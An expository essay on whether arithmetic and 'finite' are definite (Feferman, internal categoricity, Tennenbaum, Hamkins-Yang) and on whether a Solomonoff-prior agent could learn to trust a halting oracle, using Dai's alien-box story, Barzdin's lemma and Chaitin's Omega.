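The logician Solomon Feferman held that arithmetic is definite and the continuum is not. In *Conceptions of the Continuum*, Feferman (2009) calls his view conceptual structuralism. On this view, mathematics grows out of structural ideas that people construct and come to share, some of which are clearer than others. Feferman concluded that all arithmetical statements are definite because he found the conception of the natural numbers "completely clear". He called the continuum hypothesis "inherently vague" and expected no new axiom to settle it convincingly.

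In the mailing-list post *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) called this a "gut feeling" based on history and philosophy. Mathematicians had long tried and failed to settle the continuum hypothesis, and a theorem by Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay blocks most proposals for settling it with large cardinals. Philosophically, Feferman found it hard to say what the hypothesis is about without Gödel's belief that sets exist independently of us.

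Zicchetti and Fischer (2024) attribute to Feferman the principle that classical logic, with its law that every statement is either true or false, is legitimate only for a definite subject matter. This suggests testing for definiteness with a set theory that assumes "A or not A" when the quantifiers in A range over the members of a given set, but not when they range over all sets. A statement counts as definite if the theory proves "A or not A" for it. Feferman conjectured that the continuum hypothesis fails such a test, and Rathjen (2016) proved this in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. The theorem makes Feferman's position precise, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that all sets are definite, because that person has no reason to give up the classical law.

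Many philosophers tend to be more confident that arithmetic is definite than that set theory is. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, quotes Peter Koellner's judgement that there is "no convincing case" for treating rival theories of arithmetic as equally good, though he leaves open that rival answers to the continuum hypothesis might be. Koellner also appeals to the clarity of our conception of the numbers. But people who lived in a nonstandard model would find their own numbers just as clear, so several philosophers have looked for a firmer basis.

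### Proving uniqueness from inside

Dedekind's proof that all models of second-order arithmetic are isomorphic compares two structures from the outside, so it needs a set X that a Henkin model may leave out. Charles Parsons and others moved the comparison inside the theory. If both structures lie in the domain of a single Henkin model, a formula that mentions both defines X, so comprehension guarantees that X exists, and the rest of Dedekind's proof goes through. This result, called internal categoricity, is provable from the usual rules and does not assume full semantics. Väänänen (2022), in *An introduction to internal categoricity*, explains that every Henkin model contains at most one structure, up to isomorphism, that counts as the natural numbers in that model.

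Tim Button and Sean Walsh draw a further consequence, which they call intolerance. Let PA(N) say that N, with its own zero and successor, satisfies the second-order axioms. For every sentence φ of arithmetic, the usual rules prove

∀N (PA(N) → φ holds in N) ∨ ∀N (PA(N) → φ fails in N)

The rules often prove neither half of the disjunction, so this result does not show that every arithmetical question has an answer. For example, Henkin models differ on whether the machine that searches for a contradiction in second-order arithmetic ever stops. In some, the only number structure is one in which the machine runs forever, and in others it is one in which the machine stops at a nonstandard step. Kearney (2020), in *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity*, stresses that the uniqueness holds within each Henkin model, never across them.

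In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh present Parsons's attempt to draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem through a story about two mathematicians, Kurt and Michael. Each has his own words for "number", "zero" and "successor", and each learns the other's. Both can then prove that Kurt's numbers match Michael's. If they disagree about a sentence of arithmetic, they can see that one of them is wrong.

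The proof works only if "every set" covers the same sets in Kurt's induction axiom as in Michael's. Kearney argues that the story requires the two men to share a system, and that assuming this begs the question. Cheng makes a similar objection on behalf of Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman, who argued in 2025 that conflicting arithmetics can each be true in their own language. Someone who holds that view need not merge the languages.

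Parsons wanted a version that uses only the resources of number theory (Maddy and Väänänen 2022, *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*). First-order arithmetic comes close to providing one. The construction uses two copies of Peano arithmetic, plus a third in the background whose numbers can encode finite lists. A number u in the first copy corresponds to a number v in the second if some background number encodes a step-by-step matching of the numbers up to u with the numbers up to v. Induction in each copy then shows that every number in it has a partner in the other.

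Each copy's induction axioms must cover formulas that mention the other copy and the background numbers. The proof fails without the background arithmetic. Väänänen's counterexample starts with two copies of the ordinary natural numbers, with no operation connecting them, and replaces one with a nonstandard model that satisfies the same first-order sentences. No first-order sentence about the pair changes its truth value, even one that mentions both copies, so the axioms cannot prove that the two copies match.

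A more serious problem for anyone who wants definite numbers without definite power sets is that the same method works for set theory. Väänänen shows that if two membership relations on one domain both satisfy the axioms of ZF, and each set of axioms covers formulas that mention the other relation, then the two universes are isomorphic and so agree about the continuum hypothesis. If internal categoricity were enough to make arithmetic definite, it would make the continuum hypothesis definite too, and Feferman's distinction between them would fail.

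### Induction for every future predicate

Vann McGee and others start from how people use induction. People who learn induction don't think of it as limited to the formulas of their current language. If physicists introduce a new predicate tomorrow, we will accept induction for it too. On this reading, the axiom is an open-ended schema that commits us to accepting every instance in any language we might come to speak.

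The commitment excludes nonstandard models if some possible language has a predicate true of exactly the ordinary numbers. Induction for that predicate would exclude the extra numbers, as Dedekind's axiom does.

Critics reply that "any language we might come to speak" is just another way of saying "every set." Button and Walsh observe that deleting the quantifier ∀X from the front of the induction axiom changes only the notation if the variable X remains and the axiom must still hold for every subset. Maddy and Väänänen note that anyone who worries about which predicates the schema covers should worry just as much about second-order quantifiers.

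Speitel (2024), in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*, is more sympathetic, arguing that to follow a rule come what may, a speaker needs only to recognize new instances as they arise, not to grasp the totality of possible languages. That is a fair description of the speaker's state of mind, and we could give an agent the same disposition by having it extend induction to each new predicate it acquires. But the disposition alone does not fix what "number" means. The inhabitants of a nonstandard model could have it too, and they would never meet a counterexample, because no predicate available to them separates the ordinary numbers from the rest. We can say that they are missing a possible predicate only if we already know which numbers are the ordinary ones.

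### Addition that a program can carry out

People don't just describe numbers, they also calculate with them. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition. (We can label the elements of a countable model 0, 1, 2 and so on, in any order. Addition is computable if some program takes the labels of two elements and returns the label of their sum.)

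The proof uses the set A of programs that output 0 when run on their own code, and the set B of programs that output 1 when run on their own code. No program can decide a set C that contains all of A and none of B. If one could, we could write a program e that outputs 1 when its input is in C and 0 otherwise. If e were in C, it would output 1 on its own code and so be in B, but C contains nothing from B. If e were not in C, it would output 0 on its own code and so be in A, but C contains all of A.

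Now suppose that a nonstandard model has computable addition.

1. For every number k, Peano arithmetic proves that some number c is divisible by the ith prime, for each i below k, exactly when program i outputs 0 on its own code within k steps.
2. Take k to be one of the extra numbers. It is larger than every ordinary number, so the resulting c carries information about every ordinary program. If program i is in A, the ith prime divides c. If it is in B, the ith prime does not, because a program that has stopped with output 1 cannot also output 0.
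3. To find out whether a prime p divides c, search for an element d and a remainder r smaller than p such that adding d to itself until there are p copies, then adding r, gives c. Such elements exist, because division with remainder works in every model of Peano arithmetic. Since addition is computable, a program can carry out the search.
4. That program decides a set that contains all of A and none of B, which is impossible.

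So if "plus" has to stand for a function that a program can compute, there can be no extra numbers, and the argument doesn't use arbitrary subsets. But "computable" means computable in finitely many steps, and "finitely many" is the notion we were trying to make definite. Someone inside a nonstandard model would say they can add, because by their standards a program that takes a nonstandard number of steps does stop.

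A defender can answer that our practice of adding is enough to make the natural numbers definite, without the concept of computability. But people and machines actually carry out few sums, and those sums fit many different models. To extend the practice to all sums, we have to say what anyone could compute given enough time, and "enough time" has to mean a finite amount.

### Letting physical time fix the meaning

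Hartry Field, who argues in the opposite direction to Yudkowsky's dialogue, looked outside mathematics for a definite meaning of "finitely many". If time never ends and no moment is infinitely far from any other, the seconds from now on form a sequence with the structure of the natural numbers. "Finitely many" can then mean "no more than the seconds between now and some future moment". Field thought physical vocabulary could more easily have a definite meaning than mathematical vocabulary, because we are causally connected to physical things.

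Parsons doubted that anyone could accept the assumption about time without first excluding nonstandard numbers on mathematical grounds. Jared Warren and Daniel Waxman objected that Field gets the order of explanation backwards. Speitel reports that Field himself called the proposal "not entirely attractive" but knew of none better.

Parsons's objection is weaker than it looks, because Field can reply that the assumption only has to be true for the physical world to fix the meaning of "finite". Nobody has to know or state it. This makes the proposal less circular than the others, but the meaning of "finite" then depends on cosmology. If time ends, or if it contains infinitely distant moments, Field's explanation fails, and mathematicians would not notice any difference. Few of them would accept that Euclid's theorem on the infinity of primes needs support from a theory of the universe's future.

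The dependence is harmless for predictions about a physical machine, though. "This machine never stops" is true if the machine doesn't stop at any moment, regardless of which moments exist. An agent needs the mathematical notion of "finite" only when it reasons about programs that nobody is running, or when it uses arithmetic to predict what a real machine will do.

### Rules for "infinitely many"

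Speitel's own proposal is to add the quantifier "there are infinitely many" to first-order logic and to fix its meaning by two rules:

- From "there is at least one F", "there are at least two Fs", "there are at least three Fs" and so on, infer "there are infinitely many Fs".
- From "there are infinitely many Fs", infer any sentence on that list.

Only one interpretation obeys both rules. Suppose two interpretations do, and a collection counts as infinite on one of them. By the second rule it has at least n members for every n, so by the first rule it also counts as infinite on the other. Adding the axiom "no number has infinitely many numbers below it" to Peano arithmetic removes the nonstandard models, because every extra number in those models has all the ordinary numbers below it.

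No program can list all the consequences of this stronger logic. Button and Walsh think this suggests we could understand the logic only through set theory. Speitel replies that rules can fix what a word means without settling the truth of every sentence that contains it, which seems right.

The first rule has infinitely many premises, so nobody can apply it. In arithmetic, Speitel replaces it with a finite rule that lets us infer that there are infinitely many Fs if some relation arranges them in a line with a first member and no last one. A sceptic will object that this uses arithmetical ideas whose meaning is in doubt. Speitel answers that we need not make one notion fully definite before using it to explain another, and that each can help make the other more definite.

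But the finite rule fixes the meaning only if the language includes enough relations. Consider the collection of all numbers below some extra number in a nonstandard universe of sets. Every ordering of that collection in the universe that has a first member also has a last one, so inhabitants who follow the finite rule correctly call the collection finite. There is an ordering without a last member outside the universe, but it is not among their relations. We therefore still have to ask which relations there are, although the problem is milder because the rule needs only one suitable ordering for each infinite collection, not every subset.

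Speitel accepts that some dependence on the background remains, and uses it to compare "finite" with "all subsets". Transitive models of set theory are roughly those that have the right membership relation but may leave out some sets. Whether a set is finite does not vary between these models, although which subsets an infinite set has can vary. Indeterminacy about "finite" therefore requires a much worse misunderstanding of sets than indeterminacy about the power set does. This is the best argument for drawing the line where Feferman drew it, but it does not show that we are free of the worse misunderstanding. Speitel excludes that partly by Field's point that models with the wrong notion of "finite" would clash with the way we apply mathematics.

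### Same numbers, different truths

Hamkins and Yang object to the middle position on different grounds. They allow that the natural numbers may be definite but deny that this makes arithmetical truth definite. They dispute the "thence" in Feferman's remark that the conception of the numbers is clear and thence all arithmetical statements are definite.

They prove that if ZFC is consistent, it has two models with exactly the same numbers, addition and multiplication, yet some sentence of arithmetic counts as true in one and false in the other. Here is a short version of the proof.

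1. Start with a countable model M₁ of set theory that has nonstandard numbers. Its "sentences of arithmetic" include some of nonstandard length, and it classifies each of them as true or false.
2. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of sentences that M₁ classifies as true. An argument related to compactness then yields a sentence σ that is true in M₁ and a sentence τ that is false in M₁, whose code numbers satisfy exactly the same ordinary formulas.
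3. Because no formula separates the two codes, some rearrangement of M₁'s numbers preserves addition and multiplication and moves τ to σ.
4. Let M₂ be a copy of M₁ that relabels the numbers according to this rearrangement. M₂ has the same numbers and the same operations on them, but σ now plays the part that τ played in M₁, so M₂ classifies σ as false.

The logician Roman Kossak objected that σ has changed its meaning, since it plays the role in M₂ that τ plays in M₁. Hamkins and Yang answer that a sentence's meaning is what it literally asserts, and that σ is the same string of symbols in both models. They also report an example by Jim Schmerl in which the two models' collections of arithmetical truths have different structures, so no relabelling could explain the disagreement.

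Hamkins and Yang concede a more damaging point, which is that σ must have nonstandard length. Two models with the same numbers must agree about every sentence of ordinary finite length, and those are the only sentences anybody can write. Hamkins and Yang reply that this appeals to a prior notion of "ordinary finite", whose definiteness needs its own defence. That is true, but it returns us to whether "finite" is definite. It doesn't show that truth could vary once that question is settled.

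The argument doesn't undermine halting claims in any case. If two models have the same natural numbers, then either one of those numbers encodes a finished run of the program or none does, so the claim that the program halts is true in both models or false in both.

### What a halting hypothesis takes for granted

None of these proposals would convince somebody who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning. But that doubt is hard to state, because a sceptic who talks about formulas and proofs already relies on the notion of finiteness. Button and Walsh describe such a sceptic as sawing off the branch she sits on. The same problem arises for the most permissive view Cheng considers, on which every consistent theory of arithmetic is legitimate. A theory is consistent if a search for a contradiction in it never halts, so someone who thinks halting is indefinite must also think it indefinite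 which theories are legitimate.

An agent designer is in the same position as the sceptic. The Solomonoff prior sums over programs, which are finite strings that must each print the data in finitely many steps. If "finite" were indefinite, the usual computable hypothesis space would be indefinite too. A designer who accepts that space has therefore already assumed enough to make "the nth bit is 1 exactly when program n stops" a definite hypothesis. Hypotheses at every finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy need no further assumption, because their formulas quantify only over numbers, but a hypothesis that quantifies over all sets of real numbers does need one.

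An agent may have little reason to accept or reject a claim even if the claim is definite. Cheng argues that the case for choosing between rival extensions of arithmetic varies with the strength of the sentence at issue. The case for adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic is strong, because the rival theory, which adds "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", proves that the contradiction-searching machine stops when it never does. But for some sentences about whole numbers that Harvey Friedman has studied, the only known proofs use large cardinal axioms, so the case for accepting those sentences is only as good as the case for the axioms.

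Cheng thinks this calls the supposed clarity of the natural numbers into question. It seems to be a better reason to be uncertain about the natural numbers than to think they are indeterminate. A machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory with a very large cardinal either stops or runs forever, even if an agent has no way to tell which.

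## Can an agent with only computable hypotheses learn from a halting oracle?

A halting oracle is at least conceivable if every program definitely either stops or runs forever. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how we could rule out extraterrestrials one day giving us one, and *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) starts from his remark. Such a device would be a hard case for the Solomonoff prior, because all the prior's hypotheses are programs and no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts.

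### The aliens' boxes

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) turned the idea into a story. An advanced alien civilization contacts Earth and announces that some laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens offer to sell black boxes that work as halting oracles, each answering one question an hour, and supply a free sample on condition that nobody opens it. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and never find a mistake. Many people want to buy a box, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI uses the Solomonoff prior, so it assigns halting oracles zero probability and attributes all the correct answers to chance.

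Dai concluded that the prior does not fully capture our intuitive idea of learning from experience. People would stop rejecting the aliens' claim if they saw enough evidence for it.

The AI assigns positive probability to every finite run of correct answers, so the evidence can never eliminate all its hypotheses. It assigns probability zero only to the claim that the box will answer every question correctly forever, because no program prints the complete infinite string of answers.

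Any particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, and a commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* pointed out that this would be the normal case if quantum mechanics is truly random. The agent can still come to believe that the tosses are fair because its prior includes that hypothesis, but the prior includes no hypothesis under which the box is always right.

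The AI's verdict of "pure chance" is a separate mistake. Moshe Looks, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, objected that the halting problem is unsolvable only for programs of unlimited length. He argued that the AI should give some probability to a machine that answers correctly for every program up to some size S, which would be his best guess about such a box. Dai replied that this probability would be about 2^(−S), which falls towards zero as S grows, whereas a person's probability would level off at some positive value.

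Dai's figure of 2^(−S) is far larger than the probability that a box guessing at random would be right about every string of up to S bits. For S = 20, Dai's figure is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. There are about two million such strings, so random guesses would all be right with a probability of about 2^(−2,000,000). An AI that reasoned correctly from the Solomonoff prior would therefore dismiss chance almost at once and favour the idea that the box contains a good but limited method.

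### A million answers in forty bits

A theorem that Janis Barzdin published in 1968 shows how well the AI would predict. The answers to the first n halting questions look as though they contain n bits of information, but one can compress them to about 2 log n bits (with logarithms to base 2). The compressed description consists of two numbers: n itself, and k, the number of those n programs that eventually stop. To recover the answers:

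1. Run the first n programs in parallel, one step of each at a time.
2. Wait until k of them have stopped. This may take an extremely long time, but it will happen, because k is the correct count.
3. The remaining programs will never stop. Print 1 for each program that stopped and 0 for each of the others.

Each number takes about log n bits, and the instructions have a fixed length. The method doesn't solve the halting problem, because no program can calculate k for every n. But for every possible value of k, including the correct one, the Solomonoff prior contains a program with that value built in.

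The same method works for any set whose members a program can list. Kummer proved in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* that some of these sets need 2 log n bits for infinitely many n, so 2 log n is the best general bound.

Compression limits prediction error through a measure called log-loss. If an agent gives probability p to the bit that actually comes next, its log-loss on that bit is −log p. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit, and a confident mistake costs a lot. An agent that predicts with M has a total loss of −log M(x) on data x. Since a program of length L that prints x contributes 2^(−L) to M(x), the total loss is at most L. For the halting answers this gives:

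| Answers | Loss with the Solomonoff prior | Loss from coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20 bits, plus a constant | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 40 bits, plus a constant | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 60 bits, plus a constant | 1,000,000,000 bits |

The constant covers the instructions, and a few more bits mark where one number ends and the next begins. If the overhead came to 1,000 bits, the AI would still lose only about a thousandth as much as a coin-flipper over the first million answers. Whenever it gives the correct answer a probability below one half, it loses more than 1 bit, so this could happen at most 1,040 times in a million. (At one question an hour, the million answers would take about 114 years.)

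This result is stronger than the usual guarantee for the Solomonoff prior. Sterkenburg describes that guarantee as eventual convergence to correct predictions on every computable pattern, and the halting answers are not a computable pattern.

The true loss is closer to half the figures in the table. The prior counts every program whose output begins with the data, so a program can print the first 2^20 (1,048,576) answers instead of exactly a million, and writing down the exponent 20 takes only a few bits. That leaves about 20 bits for k, or one extra bit each time the number of answers doubles. This agrees with Dai's 2^(−S), since adding one bit to the length of the programs doubles their number. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves matching bounds for a related measure, the length of a program that supplies any one of the first n answers on request. About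 log n bits are always enough, and for some sets necessary.

Dai also argued that, however large S is, an AI that has seen the box answer correctly for every program of up to S bits will still assign a probability of only about 2^(−100) to the box being right for every program of up to S + 100 bits. This is roughly correct, but the larger set has 2^100 times as many programs. The AI expects a mistake somewhere among them while being almost certain about nearly every individual answer.

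The hypotheses that do so well are programs that print 1 for each program that stops within some fixed number of steps T and 0 for the rest. Such a hypothesis is right about the first n programs if all of those that ever stop do so within T steps. The AI would therefore conclude, much as Looks did, that the box is an extremely fast ordinary computer that gives up after some very large number of steps.

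No machine we could build would predict the answers this well in general. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) also gives the other half of the lemma, which concerns descriptions that a program must decompress within a computable time limit. For some lists of programs, the shortest such description of the answers grows in proportion to n instead of log n. The idealized AI avoids this problem because the Solomonoff prior is itself uncomputable.

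### Chaitin's halting probability

Suppose the aliens' device prints the digits of a number called Ω instead of answering questions. Gregory Chaitin defined Ω as the probability that a universal computer will stop if fair coin tosses supply its program. The definition requires a computer on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the computer knows when it has read a whole program. Then

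Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that stop.

If a toy computer had only the programs 0, 10 and 110, and only 0 and 110 halted, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary.

For a universal computer, the first S binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to S bits stop. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p stops. Once the total reaches the number formed by those S digits, any program of up to S bits that is still running will never stop, because stopping would add at least 2^(−S) and push the total above Ω.

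These digits cannot be compressed. If a program much shorter than S bits could print the first S digits, we could extend it to work out everything that programs of up to S bits print, and then print something else. The extended program would still be shorter than S bits, which is a contradiction. The Solomonoff prior therefore has a loss of at least n minus a constant on the first n digits of Ω, so it can't do much better than flipping a coin.

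The first 20 binary digits of Ω contain enough information to answer about a million halting questions, and the prior loses about 20 bits in predicting either the digits or the answers. That is about one bit per digit, so the prior does no better than guessing on Ω. Averaged over a million answers, the same loss is tiny, and the prior can predict almost all of them. The lecture notes describe Ω as storing the information "maximally densely".

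The AI's success with the box thus depends on which questions the scientists ask. Barzdin's lemma applies when they ask about programs in a fixed order that a computer can generate. They could instead ask about a program that adds up the running total for Ω and stops if it exceeds one half. They would next ask about three quarters if the program stops, or one quarter if it doesn't, and so on. Each answer would give them one more digit of Ω, and the AI would predict the answers no better than a coin-flipper, though no computer program could do much better.

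### Trusting the box

So far the AI has been predicting the box's output, but the scientists would usually want to know what will happen when they run a program after the box has answered. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a good strategy for this. If the box's answer is "never stops", the strategy gives probability zero to the program's stopping at any step. If the answer is "stops", it gives a small positive probability to the program's stopping at each step. It also includes a fallback in case the box turns out to be unreliable. The box's answers may be uncomputable, but the strategy takes them as input rather than computing them, so it is computable and the prior already includes it.

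In the online discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a commenter offers an apparent counterexample. Aliens sell us a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of Ω, and over several generations we verify some of them. According to the commenter, an agent with the Solomonoff prior would always give the next digit a 50% chance of being correct, however many earlier digits had been verified, while people would grow more confident in the whole sheet.

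This seems to be a mistake, because the agent has seen the sheet. The hypothesis "the digits look random, but each check agrees with the sheet" is computable. Each successful check doubles its odds relative to the hypothesis that the checks are unrelated to the sheet. If the first hypothesis takes 30 more bits to write down, 30 successful checks make the two equally probable. The 50% figure would be right only if the agent had not yet read the digit.

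This is an example of the general problem of predicting the predictable bits in an otherwise patternless sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the Solomonoff prior learns any computable pattern of this kind if its predictions are first rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Without rescaling, it can fail on very simple patterns.

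But the learning can be slow. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) studied sequences such as 001100001100…, in which each bit appears twice. The second bit of each pair copies the first, just as a successful check copies a digit from the sheet. The probability the predictor gives to the wrong value of the copy tends to zero, but they showed that these errors can add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. An agent might therefore learn to trust the box even though its total error has no limit.

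A box that was right only nine times out of ten would raise a further difficulty, because the pattern would determine only the probability of each bit. Kusum proved that a Solomonoff-style predictor built from machines with reflective oracles learns such patterns too. Whether the ordinary predictor learns them is still an open question.

### Predicting well and believing truly

An agent that has learned to trust the box may still not believe that the box is a halting oracle. Dai asked whether the Solomonoff prior might be "good enough" for practical purposes even if it never led to what we would consider correct beliefs. In the discussion of *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Abram Demski asked instead for a prior that allows "explicit recognition of a halting oracle" when there is enough evidence for one.

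The Solomonoff prior gives probabilities only to sequences of observations, and a commenter in the Ω discussion suggested that it represents no beliefs about the external world that could be true or false, such as the belief that a box is a halting oracle. Another commenter replied that some of its programs predict by reasoning in a logical theory, which can include statements about halting oracles. Such a program might deduce its predictions from the statement "this box is a halting oracle" before printing them.

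The second commenter is right that the prior includes programs like this, but they gain probability only through their predictions. A program that treats the box as an oracle and one that treats it as a very fast computer gain probability at the same rate if they predict the same observations. The shorter program remains more probable, whether or not its assumption about the box is correct. Yudkowsky's argument that the prior does nearly as well as any computable reasoner therefore supports the prior's predictions but doesn't show that the agent would recognize an oracle.

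Goertzel denied that there was anything further to recognize. He argued that to a finite mind, "uncomputable" means the same as "uncomputable with the resources I have", since no evidence the mind could understand would distinguish them. This explains why the agent may never observe a difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. If the box is a very fast computer, there is some program that runs for longer than the computer can follow, and the box would give a wrong answer about it if asked, even if nobody ever asks.

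The distinction hardly matters for deciding whether to buy a box. Hal Finney, another participant in the discussion, observed in *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005) that a box that solves every problem we give it is probably worth the money even if it isn't a true oracle. An AI that followed the Solomonoff prior correctly could agree and let people buy the boxes while doubting the aliens' explanation.

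### What evidence would be enough?

People would also have difficulty recognizing an oracle. If a program stops, running it long enough will show whether the box's answer was right, but no general method can calculate how long to wait. If the program never stops, no run of any length can show whether the answer was right, because an observer can't rule out that the program will stop later. Only a proof can confirm that it never stops.

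The scientists can make a "stops" answer more testable by asking whether the program stops within a thousand steps, a million steps and so on. A true oracle must eventually answer yes for some number of steps, but a false one could hold off until the number is so large that no one could ever run the program that long.

Proofs don't solve this problem, because no program can calculate a limit on how long the proofs of such answers need to be, as Leitsch and colleagues show. With such a limit, we could solve the halting problem by checking every proof up to that length. They suggest testing the box on questions whose answers people have already proved. This could expose a fake but never verify an oracle, although it would be striking if the box answered questions with difficult proofs as quickly as those with easy ones.

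We might suspect that the aliens know which questions we can check. In 2004 Harvey Friedman described a similar device, a Crystal Ball from "hyperaliens" that answers halting questions about small machines. In *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, Chow (2004) imagined a second group of aliens who warn us that the first are frauds who have monitored our mathematics and stored in the Crystal Ball every answer we can verify. The second group offers an ordinary computer that is 10^100 times faster than ours. Chow saw no more reason to believe one group than the other.

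Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, accepted that refuting this "paranoia" was the main problem, but expected that choosing test machines at random could solve it. If the second group were right, they should also be able to name a machine on which the Crystal Ball fails. Random questions would make a list of stored answers much less plausible, but they would do little to rule out an ordinary computer fast enough to work out the answers to all the questions we could check.

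Finney raised a version of this worry. The aliens might have an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and the box would then pass many tests without being an oracle. Dai (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, answered that we could generate hard problems by choosing a random solution first and building the problem around it, so that we would know the answer without solving the problem. But an ordinary computer can still solve these problems, given enough time.

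Interactive tests can go further. In an example from Leitsch and colleagues, a device reports that two networks have different structures. The tester secretly picks one of the two, scrambles the labels on its points and has the device identify it. If the networks really have the same structure, the device can do no better than chance, so its probability of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. Similar methods work for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. They do not extend to the halting problem. As a commenter in the Ω discussion argued, any test we can carry out is a finite computation, so a longer finite computation could find which answers would pass.

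In his first reply to Dai, Finney argued that if we doubt that the aliens could build an enormously powerful ordinary computer, we should doubt even more that they could build something infinitely powerful. This argument is persuasive only if we are confident about physics. If the laws of nature allow halting oracles, building one might be easier than faking one, and each fake that the scientists rule out would make a real oracle more probable. An agent with only computable hypotheses cannot reason this way about a real oracle, because it has to explain each success with a more powerful fake.

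A commenter in *from the weird math questions department* points out that we can't fully test any black box, even one that is supposed to add two numbers. But the Solomonoff prior includes a short program that adds, so after enough correct sums the agent will be nearly certain that the box will go on adding correctly. No amount of evidence could make it equally confident that a supposed halting oracle will always be right.

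Suppose a designer added the hypothesis "this box is always right about halting", with an initial weight 2^(−100) times that of all the ordinary-computer hypotheses together. If the scientists ask about programs in a fixed order, the combined weight of the ordinary-computer hypotheses roughly halves, relative to the new one, only each time the number of correct answers doubles. The new hypothesis would then need about 2^100, or 10^30, correct answers to reach equal weight. If the scientists ask for digits of Ω instead, the relative weight roughly halves with each correct answer, so a hundred or so would be enough. But to update on those answers, the agent would have to know whether they were the true digits of Ω, and no program can determine this.

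## Does a computable reasoner gain anything from uncomputable hypotheses?

An AI with the Solomonoff prior can predict a halting oracle's answers to a fixed list of questions almost perfectly, but it can never adopt the hypothesis that the answers come from an oracle. Whether this is a loss depends on what an agent needs hypotheses for. In the 2009 exchange that Dai started, Yudkowsky treated hypotheses as tools for prediction. He argued that the prior already covers all computable reasoning, so no computable reasoner can out-predict it by more than a fixed amount, a bound that has a short proof.

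### The bound on log-loss

Let ν be any computable method of prediction, and let ν(x) be the probability it gives to data that begin with x. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, writes the Solomonoff prior in a form that adds up such methods directly:

M(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x)

The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The sum includes every computable method, along with semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below. (It agrees with the earlier sum over programs up to a constant factor.) The bound then follows:

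1. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least w(ν) × ν(x). This is dominance.
2. The total log-loss on x is −log ν(x) for the rival and −log M(x) for the Solomonoff predictor, because the probabilities of successive bits multiply together.
3. Taking logarithms in step 1 gives

loss of M on x ≤ loss of ν on x + log(1/w(ν))

If a rival method has weight 2^(−100) in the Solomonoff mixture, the Solomonoff predictor's total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most 100 bits, whether the sequence is a thousand bits long or a trillion.

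The proof makes no assumption about where x came from, so the bound holds even if a halting oracle produces the data, although both predictors may then do badly. In contrast, Solomonoff's theorem that the predictor converges to the true probabilities requires the data to come from a computable distribution.

Dai accepted that a human who is in effect a program cannot beat the Solomonoff predictor, but he wondered about someone who used uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. Commenters on the online post *does solomonoff always win* discussed a simple case in which a person asks a halting oracle for the digits of Chaitin's Ω and then predicts them perfectly. One replied that "ask the oracle for Ω" is a computable strategy, so the Solomonoff predictor should learn it too. That seems right if both can consult the oracle. If only the person can, the bound doesn't apply, because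 the person's predictions no longer come from a program with the same inputs as the predictor.

Demski raised a different problem with Yudkowsky's defence. It doesn't single out the narrower space, because many uncomputable priors dominate the Solomonoff prior and so satisfy the same bound. One candidate was a distribution by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which is not even limit-computable. But Demski conceded that a real agent can only approximate such a prior by computation, and no computable approximation can dominate the Solomonoff prior. A wider prior would therefore have to offer something other than better predictions.

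The Solomonoff prior has a similar limitation, since a real agent can only approximate it. Hutter states that if a program can calculate a predictor's probabilities to any desired accuracy, that predictor does not dominate all the computable ones. Yudkowsky's guarantee applies to an ideal reasoner.

### A sequence that always goes against the predictor

Dai's next reply measured performance by prediction errors instead of log-loss. In his example, a being with a hypercomputer works out which bit the Solomonoff predictor assigns the higher probability, and always supplies the other. Dai compares the predictor with a program that always predicts "0".

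- When the predictor favours 0, the next bit is 1, and both are wrong.
- When the predictor favours 1, the next bit is 0, and only the predictor is wrong.

The rival therefore gains a point whenever the predictor favours 1. This happens infinitely often, because if the predictor favoured 0 in every round from some point on, every later bit would be 1. A program could print that sequence, so the predictor would eventually give 1 a probability close to 1, which contradicts the assumption that it favours 0. So a one-line program's lead over the Solomonoff predictor, counted in correct guesses, grows without limit.

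Yudkowsky answered that the relevant theorem is about accumulated log-loss. He compared the sequence to a row of doors behind which someone has placed ladies and tigers to make one particular predictor choose wrong every time. Almost any other rule would do better, including always taking the door on the right. But he expected the predictor's probabilities to move so close to one half that its total log-loss would be only finitely greater than that of someone who treated the doors as coin tosses.

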